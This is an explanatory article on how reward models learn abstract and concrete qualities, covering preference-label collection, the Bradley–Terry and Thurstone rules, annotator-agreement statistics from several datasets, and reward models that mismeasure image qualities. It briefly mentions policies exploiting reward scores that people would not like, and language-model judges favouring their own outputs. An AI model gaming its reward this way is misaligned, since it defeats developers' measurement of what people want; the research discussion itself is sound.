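# Teaching reward models abstract qualities and concrete attributes

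## What reward models learn from, and what makes a quality abstract

A reward model gives an AI output a score meant to predict how people would judge it. Developers use the scores to train another model, the policy, to produce outputs that score well. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, because people can usually still tell which of two answers is better.

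Some of those judgements concern broad qualities, such as whether an answer is helpful or a synthetic voice sounds natural. Others concern narrow attributes, such as length or pitch. It is plausible that reward models learn the broad qualities less reliably, and that breaking them into parts would help. Food scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. "Creamy" is a vague word, yet a company changing a yogurt recipe needs to know whether the new version is creamier. The field of sensory science developed around training people to answer such questions.

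### From a choice between two answers to a trained policy

To collect a preference label, developers start with a prompt, the text a user would type. The model in training, or a closely related one, writes two responses, and an annotator picks the better one, which is recorded as the label. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while the AI company Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers then commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice for training, which removes the difference between a strong preference and a slight one. Because the label only compares the two responses, the preferred one may still be bad or even incorrect.

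The assessors may be contract workers following long written instructions, ordinary users whose chatbot has offered them two replies, or language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of AI labels to a 2022 project that combined human judgements of helpfulness with machine judgements of harmlessness. Some attributes don't require an assessor. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can generate one poem with that instruction and one without it, and mark the first as preferred.

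To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response together. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that an assessor prefers response A to response B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37. The probability is then 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that assessors will choose A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 gives 88 times in 100, and equal scores give 50.

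Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example it is 0.31 if the assessor picked A and 1.31 if the assessor picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a raw score has no absolute meaning. The test of a reward model is how well it predicts choices it has not seen, and how a policy trained on it behaves.

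In the last step the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β × D(π, π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and r(x, y) is its score. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy with enough freedom will find responses that score well and that people would not like.

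A binary label also carries very little information about why one response was better. Some newer reward models write a critique of both responses before choosing, so their reasons can be checked. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), compared such critiques with the reasons human assessors had given for the same pairs. Between 20 and 30% of the models' correct choices came with a flawed critique, and for one small model it was 44%. The mismatch almost vanished on mathematics problems, because bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time. A language model made the comparisons, so it may have counted some sound but unusual critiques as flawed. Even so, matching the label is weak evidence that a model has understood the judgement behind it.

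### One scale underneath

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry rule in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Their problem was closer to reward modeling than chess is. Bradley recalled in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that his interest began with sensory testing, where there is often no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly, so it helps to give them only a few samples at a time. The rule reached RLHF through psychology. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the 2017 paper that launched modern RLHF justified the rule as a special case of a general theory of how people choose among options.

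Psychology also supplied the main alternative. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people are inconsistent. Show someone the same two handwriting samples on different days and the verdict may change. He reasoned that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that a person prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other, the rule is

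P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where u_A and u_B are the average impressions that A and B make, σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (Thurstone's full version adds a correlation term, because an assessor in a generous mood may think better of both samples.) In his simplest case every σ is equal and serves as the unit of measurement. A gap of one unit then gives Φ(1/√2), or 76%. Working backwards, a 73% preference implies a gap of about 0.87 units. Sensory scientists call a gap in these units d-prime, and they have several tests for estimating it.

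The two rules differ only in the shape of the noise, which is logistic in one and normal in the other. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that the fitted results are usually very similar, and Bradley found the same. The choice between the rules therefore matters less than the assumption they share, that each item has a single position on a single underlying scale. Thurstone allowed that scale to be anything people can think of as "more" or "less", and his examples included lifted weights, shades of grey and the excellence of handwriting.

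Assuming a single scale is natural for weights, but the assumption may not hold for excellence. It implies, for instance, that if people mostly prefer A to B and B to C, they will mostly prefer A to C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry rule, along with the absence of differences between annotators, and notes that real data often violate them. Few people would defend the rule as a literal account of human values, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to something more complicated.

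Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements as long as prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen did not split the group. Bradley gives a small example of such a split, in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. The first taster chose the pork from diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. When their judgements are pooled, the diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their twenty comparisons each, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. Thirty judgements prove little about pork, but a reward model fitted to pooled labels combines judgements in the same way and can hide the same kind of disagreement.

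The assumption still often holds. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the rule usually fitted well. When it didn't, he noticed that one or more of the items often had a characteristic the others lacked. This suggests that a single scale works when the items differ in roughly one way, but fits less well when assessors have to weigh different kinds of difference against each other.

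### The range from concrete to abstract

A concrete attribute is a single property that someone can point to or measure, while an abstract quality is a broad judgement that combines several properties. Most terms that developers care about fall somewhere in between. Where a term falls depends on how many properties it combines, whether any measure of it exists apart from the assessor's opinion, and whether the judgement depends partly on what the assessor likes.

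| Term | Properties combined | Outside measurement | Does liking enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | One | Yes, a program can count | No |
| Verbosity | Length, set against what the question needed | For the length only | A little, since the word implies excess |
| Coherence | Order, consistency, links between sentences | None that settles the matter | Slightly |
| Naturalness (of speech) | Pitch, rhythm, pronunciation, background noise and more | For some of the parts | Often |
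| Helpfulness | Accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, tone and more | For some of the parts | Yes, and it depends on who is asking |

The order of the last three rows is debatable. Listeners' personal preferences affect naturalness ratings if the developer asks which voice sounds "better", but much less if the developer defines naturalness strictly, as how easily a listener could mistake the voice for a recording of a person.

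A term can have some of the three features without having all of them, as examples from sensory science show. *Standard Terminology Relating to Sensory Evaluation of Materials and Products* (2017), from the international standards body ASTM, defines the "body" of a food as consistency, compactness of texture, fullness, flavour or some combination of these, so the term covers several properties but doesn't imply liking. "Malodor" refers only to smell, but the smell has to be one that people dislike in a given context. A sweaty note is a malodor on a person but may be welcome in a cheese. Sweetness is a single property and doesn't imply liking, but a person has to report how sweet a food tastes because a laboratory can measure only the sugar.

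Sensory scientists require two of the three features in a lexicon, their agreed list of terms for describing a type of product. According to Suwonsichon's *The Importance of Sensory Lexicons for Research and Development of Food Products* (2019), each term must describe a single property and must not express liking. The terms don't need an outside measurement. Most flavours have none, so trained tasters take the place of instruments.

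### Describing and liking

A sensory panel is a small group of people who have learned to use such a list. They make descriptive judgements about how much of an attribute is present, regardless of whether they enjoy it. Affective judgements, which are about liking or preference, come from consumers. The Society of Sensory Professionals, in *Recommendations for Publications Containing Sensory Data* (2018), says researchers should never use trained descriptive panellists to find out what people like. The same guidance does allow consumers to rate the intensity of an attribute when a study needs less detail.

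Descriptive panels and liking tests use different people for practical reasons. *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products* reports that panellists train for 10 to 120 hours, partly to learn to keep their own tastes out of their scores. This makes them good at measuring products but poor stand-ins for shoppers. Stone, in *Example food* (2018), says the best size for a descriptive panel is 12, with each person judging every product several times, and recommends 75 to 100 people for a test of liking. The liking test needs more people because it measures a population's preferences, while a dozen careful people are enough to measure a product.

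By this standard, the usual preference label is an odd hybrid of a consumer test and a trained panel. An assessor can say which of two samples is sweeter as easily as which is nicer, but labelers are typically asked for an overall preference, as untrained consumers are in food research. *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* points out that such a test shows which product people choose but not how much they like it. Yet the labelers are often professionals with detailed instructions, so they more closely resemble a trained panel. Lambert considers it an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values, which a sensory scientist would want to know before running the test.

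With either kind of judgement, developers need to know how far assessors agree. The raw percentage is misleading because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two assessors by dividing their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of assessors and with missing ratings, and it can treat small differences on a rating scale as less serious than large ones.

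Kappa and alpha both fall when nearly all the items get the same score. Suppose two assessors each pass 95 of 100 answers and fail 5, but never fail the same one. They agree on 90 answers. They would agree on 90.5 by chance alone, so kappa is −0.05, and alpha is almost identical. If each had passed half the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. A low kappa for an attribute may therefore mean that assessors cannot judge it, or only that the answers they saw hardly varied in that attribute.

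## How reliably abstract and concrete qualities are judged and learned

Calling judgments of a quality "reliable" can mean at least four things: (1) assessors agree with each other; (2) a model can predict their labels; (3) the labels, or a model's scores, measure the intended quality and not something that usually accompanies it; and (4) a score still measures that quality after a developer has trained a policy to maximise it. The idea that broad qualities are less reliable than narrow attributes seems natural if reliability means agreement, since two people who count the words in an answer will get the same number but may disagree about whether it was helpful. A quality can be reliable in one sense but not another, so each sense needs its own evidence.

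### Agreement in HelpSteer2

One of the best-documented preference datasets, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), contradicts the common belief about agreement. NVIDIA collected its ratings to train reward models. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA removed prompts that were not in English or that contained code, because it did not expect its annotators to be competent in other languages or in code. Each of the 10,681 prompts in the final dataset has two responses from different sources. NVIDIA's own models wrote most of the responses, and another company's model and human writers supplied about 14%.

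Roughly 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the three were more than 2 points apart on helpfulness. The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that squares the gap between two ratings, so that a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as heavily as a 0 against a 1. They reported it at three stages:

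| Attribute | First collection | After clearer guidelines and checks | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

After the first collection, NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, settled edge cases in the guidelines, such as whether annotators should consider earlier turns in the conversation when rating coherence. They removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Where five people had rated a response, they kept only the ratings from the three who agreed most. Finally, they dropped every prompt for which annotators still differed by more than 2 points on the helpfulness of either response, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, they discarded about half of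 the annotations.

Annotators agreed far more about helpfulness, the broadest of the five terms, than about verbosity, the one closest to something a program could count. The fairest comparison is the first collection, before any selection, where kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.342 for verbosity. Selection probably accounts for much of the later widening of the gap. The team kept the annotators who agreed and called in extra ones only when the disagreement was about helpfulness, and kappa at that stage was 0.706 for helpfulness and 0.536 for verbosity. The team then filtered on helpfulness but not on verbosity, which raised the kappa for helpfulness by 0.085 and the one for verbosity by 0.012.

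The other objection is more serious, because kappa falls when scores hardly vary. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so nearly all the responses were coherent. Its standard deviation was 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.76 for verbosity. In this weighted kappa, the squared difference expected by chance is twice the variance of the ratings. The final kappas therefore imply that two annotators typically differed by about 0.8 points on helpfulness and 0.7 on coherence and verbosity. If the published standard deviations are for scores averaged over three annotators, as seems likely, the typical difference is roughly 0.9 points for all five attributes.

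The annotators probably judged helpfulness no more precisely than verbosity. They disagreed by similar amounts on every attribute, and the responses varied more in helpfulness. A reward model still benefits from this variation, since it learns from differences that are large relative to the noise. But the high kappa for helpfulness depends on this set of responses as much as on the attribute itself, and a different set could give verbosity the higher kappa.

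### Later datasets

The order also held in data collected for *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges. For comparison, three trained raters from an in-house team at Amazon scored 5,364 answers from nine models on six qualities. Agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.47 for both helpfulness and completeness, 0.31 for logical correctness, and about 0.15 for conciseness, faithfulness and the soundness of the reasoning.

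Raw agreement, by contrast, was higher for conciseness. All three raters gave the same score for conciseness 88% of the time, and for helpfulness only 68% of the time. Part of the reason is that conciseness had a five-point scale and helpfulness a seven-point one, so raters had less room to differ on conciseness. The larger part is probably that nearly every answer was concise. The 88% is a reason to trust a particular conciseness score. But as the 0.15 shows, the labels contain very little information for training a model to tell concise answers from padded ones. When a more expert team rated 210 of the answers again, its average scores correlated with the original ones at 0.56 for helpfulness and 0.12 for conciseness.

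One way around this problem is to construct answers that vary on purpose. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a test set of 100 chatbot exchanges. A language model wrote the exchanges and labeled each answer, with deliberate conflicts such as answers that were factually wrong but natural in tone. A second round of annotation, done without access to the original labels, covered 50 of the exchanges. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 for naturalness, 0.78 for satisfaction and helpfulness, 0.62 for factual accuracy, 0.57 for specificity and 0.51 for response length.

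The order again seems to reverse the common belief, but the scoring and the task both weaken this evidence. Length and factual accuracy had unordered categories, so their kappas gave no credit for near misses, while the four-point scales for the broad qualities did. The figures also don't measure agreement between two independent people. The second round partly tested whether an annotator could recognise the effect the writer was aiming at, and a deliberately robotic answer is easy to spot.

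Three kinds of quality appear in some form in all three datasets:

| Quality | HelpSteer2, first collection | *Play Favorites* | *Autorubric* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Verbosity, conciseness or length | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The columns use different statistics, so only the order within each column is meaningful. The bottom row is less concrete than it sounds, because annotators had to judge what a question needed. Those for *Play Favorites* judged whether an answer stuck to the question, and those for *Autorubric* judged whether it was too brief, too verbose or just right. Preference datasets rarely include a truly concrete attribute, because developers don't hire people to count words. The belief that people agree better about such attributes is probably true, but it doesn't help much with the attributes developers ask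 people to rate.

### Readers who barely agreed

The best recent support for the belief comes from a study of fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the other came from a model without that training. The students chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, the emotion it provoked and narrative complexity, and then chose an overall favourite. They could not choose a tie.

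Alpha averaged 0.070, ranging from 0.018 for narrative complexity to 0.186 for empathy. Two readers picked the same story 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste rather than careless work. The readers spent about two to seven minutes on a typical pair, and they were unanimous on three pairs where one story was clearly better. Each reader's overall choice also tended to follow their choices on particular dimensions, which varied from reader to reader.

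That last point is less convincing than the others. A halo effect, in which an overall impression spreads into the separate ratings, would produce the same pattern. Each reader also judged each pair only once, so it is unknown how often they would repeat their own choices. Some of the disagreement could be taste, and some could come from readers picking almost at random between two stories they found about equally good.

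Readers had judged the same five dimensions much more reliably in an earlier study, where the stories came from people and from a range of older, often weaker models, and so differed much more in quality. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability on which 1 is perfect, was 0.60 for the average of several readers' ratings in that study and about 0.27 for averages of five readers in the newer experiment. The tasks also differed, since the earlier readers rated stories and the later ones chose between pairs, but the comparison fits the HelpSteer2 results for coherence. Agreement falls when samples are close in quality, and as models improve, samples will often be close on qualities that used to separate them.

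### Many noisy tasters, one steady average

A quality can be measured reliably even when individuals disagree about it. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based meat and dairy products. At least 100 untrained consumers rated each product on how similar it was to the animal product it imitated. This quality is abstract because it combines flavour, texture, appearance and a memory of the original. Alpha between individual tasters was 0.077, almost as low as for the stories. But when the researchers split the panel in two and compared the halves' average rankings, reliability was 0.825.

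Averaging cancels out the parts of each rating that are peculiar to one person. A standard formula in the theory of measurement, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability R of an average of n people when the reliability of one person is r:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.077, the average of 50 tasters should have a reliability of about 0.81, close to the observed figure for half a panel. The formula also reproduces the 0.27 for five readers of stories, and it can estimate how many assessors are needed to reach a given reliability. If kappa and alpha are taken as rough stand-ins for r, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 5 annotators for helpfulness at the level of HelpSteer2's first collection, 8 for verbosity and 20 for coherence. It would take about 50 people for either the plant-based foods or the stories.

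The formula assumes that people differ at random around a shared answer. If they split into groups with different answers, as Bradley's two pork tasters seemed to, a larger panel makes the average more stable but still misleading. Even a stable average may not predict what one person will think. The median taster ranked two products in the same order as the rest of the panel only 65% of the time. The figure was 69% for averages of three tasters and 73% for averages of five.

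For preference data, three annotators per response may be enough to judge helpfulness when the responses differ widely, but far too few to judge a subtle quality when all the responses are good. In the second case, a developer who sees an alpha of 0.07 might conclude that the quality is too subjective to judge reliably, when the problem is partly that there are too few annotators.

### Predicting the labels

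Overall accuracy, the usual measure of how well a reward model predicts human choices, doesn't show how well the model predicts each quality. Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to output a separate score for each of five attributes. It chose the better response 92% of the time on RewardBench, the highest result on that benchmark in June 2024. But the benchmark only tests choices between a better and a worse response, so a model could do very well on it while scoring verbosity inaccurately.

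In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge their 100 chatbot exchanges and compared its verdicts with the reference labels. Kappa was 0.72 for naturalness, 0.65 for satisfaction, 0.64 for factual accuracy, 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.55 for both specificity and response length. For helpfulness, the model matched the exact label only 38% of the time but was within one step 85% of the time. It erred mainly by marking too high, giving 64 answers the top mark for helpfulness when only 20 had that reference label.

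Length was harder to judge than it should have been. The model labelled 81% of answers correctly, but calling every answer "just right" would have scored 66%. It recognised 14 of the 20 answers that were too brief and only 2 of the 14 that were too verbose. Fourteen is a small sample, and whether an answer is too long depends on what the question needed, but a program could have measured the length of every answer exactly.

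A test of grading chemistry answers gives the belief more support. Students explained a concept in about 120 words, and teaching assistants marked each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Gemini's agreement with the human marks was 0.93 on whether a student had said that the fifth electron of silicon feels a higher core charge. Agreement was 0.32 on whether the student had fully explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and −0.39 on whether the student had partially explained it. The negative figure is worse than chance, because the model kept giving credit where the human grader had not. These figures are rough because there were only about 30 answers per criterion. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, agreement was only 0.37 on the plain statement that the frequency of light is proportional to its energy.

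Criteria that involve numbers are not always easy for a model to check. When two language models graded research reports against 931 criteria, they disagreed on 21.5% of all verdicts and 28% of those about critical analysis. They disagreed on 37% of verdicts about quantitative thresholds, although there were only 30 of these. A number may be exact, but finding the right one in a long report and deciding whether it satisfies the criterion still takes judgement.

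A study of food compares broad and narrow qualities more directly. In *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025) gave language models the ingredients and nutrition facts of two plant-based products and asked which one tasters had rated higher on a given quality. They used only pairs whose ratings clearly differed. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time about saltiness and 74% about greasiness, but only 39% about overall satisfaction and 45% about whether people would buy the product. The difference was smaller for OpenAI's o1-preview, which was right 75% of the time about saltiness and 64% about satisfaction. The models date from 2024, so the scores themselves are of historical interest.

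The researchers also tried a crude rule that picked the product with more fat and salt. It was right about satisfaction 73% of the time, as often as a rule that judged saltiness by comparing sodium. The nutrition facts contained the information needed to predict satisfaction, but the models failed to use it, so their failure is weak evidence that abstract qualities are harder to predict. The dataset has only 41 plant-based products and the rule may not generalise, but it shows that a model's failure on a broad quality doesn't prove that the quality is unpredictable.

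The newer models in *TASTEBENCH* did about as well as an ordinary person. On pairs that the tasters had also judged, the best model agreed with the panel's ranking 66% of the time, against 65% for the median taster. Thomas and colleagues also tried three ways of representing the molecules in each food. These identified a molecule as sweet, bitter, sour or umami with 84% to 90% accuracy, but the choice among them made no reliable difference to predictions about whole foods. This is not surprising, since a molecule's taste is only one of many things that determine whether an oat drink resembles milk. It suggests that measuring one attribute more accurately may not improve predictions about the whole.

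The automated story judge looked dependable before the experiment. It was a group of language models that the researchers had tuned on the older stories, where its ratings correlated at 0.64 with the human average. It then preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of the new pairs, while the readers gave that model 55.2% of their votes. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because if the readers had split four to three in favour of the reasoning model every time, it would have won every pair with only 57% of the votes. A clearer sign of error is that when two DeepSeek models were compared, the readers gave the reasoning model only 43% of their votes, but the judge preferred it in 19 of 20 pairs. According to *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. This can't explain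 the DeepSeek result, because those pairs hardly differed in sentence length.

### Scores that measure something else

A model can predict its labels well without measuring the intended quality if the labels measure something else. In HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. Correctness may be most of what makes a chatbot's answer helpful, or annotators may have decided whether the answer was right and based both ratings on that; the correlation fits either explanation.

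The meaning of a helpfulness rating can change between datasets. In NVIDIA's earlier dataset, which used an older model, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. In HelpSteer2, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.94 and the correlation with coherence fell to 0.50. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers were coherent, factual accuracy did more to separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones, though the prompts and the number of annotators had also changed. A reward model trained on the newer ratings might therefore give coherence little weight, and it would have few incoherent examples from which to correct this.

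Images provide the clearest case of a score that measures the wrong thing. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-Ended Image Quality Perception*, collected 180 generated images, 30 for each of six qualities. Six professional annotators scored them from 1 to 5. The instructions told them to judge the named quality first and to let general attractiveness adjust the score only if the image passed that test. The researchers then compared these scores with those of three reward models trained on people's overall preferences between images:

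| Quality | Reliability of the annotators' average | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human vitality | 0.92 | −0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Correct lettering | 0.91 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Tactile appeal | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Surrealist coherence | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Consistent lighting | 0.68 | −0.46 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| Cinematic storytelling | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

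The last three columns are correlations with the annotators' scores. All three models did well on surrealist coherence and cinematic storytelling, which are very abstract qualities, but were useless for lettering, which anyone who can read can check. The annotators were more reliable on lettering than on cinematic storytelling, so the reliability of their scores doesn't explain this result. A better explanation is that pictures with good cinematic storytelling are usually attractive, while a misspelled sign needn't make a picture less attractive.

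Tang and colleagues probably overstate the result when they argue that the negative correlations show models reversing human judgement. With 30 images, correlations of up to about 0.36 in either direction can easily arise by chance. Only ImageReward's −0.46 for lighting exceeds that, and it shrinks to −0.21 when calculated from ranks, so a few images may be responsible. It is safer to conclude that there was no relationship. Reward models had similar trouble on a separate test of whether generated hands had the right anatomy, where PickScore and HPSv2 had correlations of 0.00 and 0.01 with human ratings.

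Q-Align, a general image-quality scorer that accepts questions, often scored images too high even when the prompt named the quality to judge. Human annotators had given 81 of the 180 images a score of 3 or lower on the relevant quality, and Q-Align gave 36 of those a 4 or higher. For human vitality and tactile appeal, it did so for 20 of 34 such images. A system that answered narrower visual questions about each image and compared it with scored examples did so for only 7 of the 81. The information needed to judge the quality was therefore visible in many of these images, but Q-Align gave too much weight to how good they looked overall.

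*WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in video. It tested ten models that generate a scene the user can steer with keyboard commands. It used Q-Align to score how good the frames looked, and calculated from the motion in the video whether the scene moved in the right direction and how soon it responded. The best-looking model came last on both the direction and the speed of its response to movement commands. The study compared video generators and didn't test reward models, but a developer who judged overall quality by visual quality would have picked the model that followed those commands worst.

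### Scores under training

There is much less evidence on whether a score still measures the same quality when a policy is trained to raise it, because a proper test requires training policies against both broad and narrow qualities and having people judge the results. In the closest study to this, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small policy on 321 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. The reward was the share of criteria that Gemini judged the response to meet. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 steps, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

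The early gain is uncertain. The researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts, and when a different model judged fresh responses, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be chance. The judge's own scores went down during the later fall, so the policy was not fooling its judge. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some of those about content and facts did not improve. Narrow, easily checked criteria may be easier for a policy to satisfy, which helps when they are what the developer wants but is a danger when they are only a proxy for it.

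### Where the gap lies

The evidence doesn't support a general gap in how much raters agree on abstract and concrete qualities. Raters agree well on helpfulness when answers vary, but poorly on psychological depth when stories are similar. They also agree poorly on coherence and conciseness, which sound more specific than helpfulness, because the texts being compared are similar. There is some evidence that models have more trouble predicting judgements of how well something is explained, but they also miss concrete problems such as excessive length and disagree about numerical thresholds.

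The clearest difference between qualities is in how well scores measure them, and it does not match the division between abstract and concrete. General preference models track cinematic storytelling well but barely track lettering. A score may fail to measure a quality that can be poor in an otherwise appealing output, such as lettering, anatomy, lighting or human vitality in images. The existing results on training are too limited to show whether broad or narrow qualities are learned more reliably.

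## Why one overall preference label teaches an abstract quality poorly

An assessor who picks the more helpful of two answers has to notice how they differ in accuracy, completeness, clarity and so on, and then decide how much each difference matters. The label records only the final choice. Assessors can disagree or make mistakes at both steps. Some of these differences and mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate, so they increase the number of labels needed but don't make the learned score much less accurate. Mistakes that most assessors share don't cancel out, and the reward model learns them more exactly as labels are added.

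### The same differences, weighed differently

Suppose answer A is more complete than answer B but less clear. On some common scale the differences are Δ = (1.0, −0.6), with completeness first and clarity second. An assessor who gives the two attributes the weights w = (w₁, w₂) forms the total

w·Δ + e = w₁ × 1.0 + w₂ × (−0.6) + e

where e is random error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The assessor picks A if the total is above zero.

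Now let the weights differ between assessors, following a normal distribution with average w̄ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each weight varies and whether the two vary together. Across assessors, w·Δ has mean w̄·Δ and variance ΔᵀΣΔ. If the error is independent of the weights, the two variances add, and the share of assessors who pick A is

P(A) = Φ(w̄·Δ / √(σ² + ΔᵀΣΔ))

This is Thurstone's rule with a second source of noise that grows with the differences between the answers. Psychologists have long used models in which a judge's weights vary. De Soete and Carroll (1983) developed a way to estimate such a model from paired comparisons in *A maximum likelihood method for fitting the wandering vector model*. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that models with randomly varying tastes are flexible but hard to estimate.

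If the average weights are 0.6 for completeness and 0.4 for clarity, the numerator is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If each weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.4, then ΔᵀΣΔ = 0.16 + 0.0576 = 0.2176. With σ = 0.5, the denominator is √(0.25 + 0.2176) ≈ 0.68, so about 70% of assessors pick A. The table compares this with two simpler cases. Its last column gives the smallest odd number of assessors whose majority would favour A at least 95% of the time.

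| What assessors judge | Fraction | Share picking A | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, with varying weights | 0.36 / 0.68 | 70% | 15 |
| Overall quality, with shared weights | 0.36 / 0.50 | 76% | 9 |
| Completeness only | 1.00 / 0.50 | 98% | 1 |

Most of the gain from asking about completeness alone comes from no longer weighing it against A's lack of clarity. Agreement on the weights accounts for only the increase from 70% to 76%. The comparison assumes that people judge completeness at least as accurately as they judge overall quality. A developer who collects separate answers still has to decide how to combine them.

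Varying weights increase the number of labels needed, but they need not bias the average. They enlarge the fraction's denominator but not its numerator, so the majority still favours whichever answer the average weights favour. *Nonseparable Multinomial Choice Models in Cross-Section and Panel Data* (2017), an econometrics paper, shows more generally that for nearly equal pairs, the rate at which choices change with the attributes is proportional to the average weights. This result requires that the data include such pairs and that the remaining noise be unrelated to the weights.

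The average is less reliable when the differences are large. In the example, A's share could never exceed 78%, however much the differences between the answers were scaled up in proportion, because the other 22% of people have weights that favour B. A reward model that assumes constant noise would therefore underestimate the difference in quality. Unequal variation in the weights causes a related problem. If the weight on completeness had a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.4, a one-unit advantage in completeness alone would win 74% of choices, and a one-unit advantage in clarity alone would win 73%. A standard model would give the two attributes almost equal weight, although the average weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. It can therefore undervalue attributes that people disagree about.

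The best evidence that weights differ comes from language models acting as judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs and, separately, decide which answer had more of each of 87 attributes. They excluded two small models that usually picked whichever answer came second. When two of the remaining models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one home workout request, the models split 8 to 11 over the better answer. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the first more insightful.

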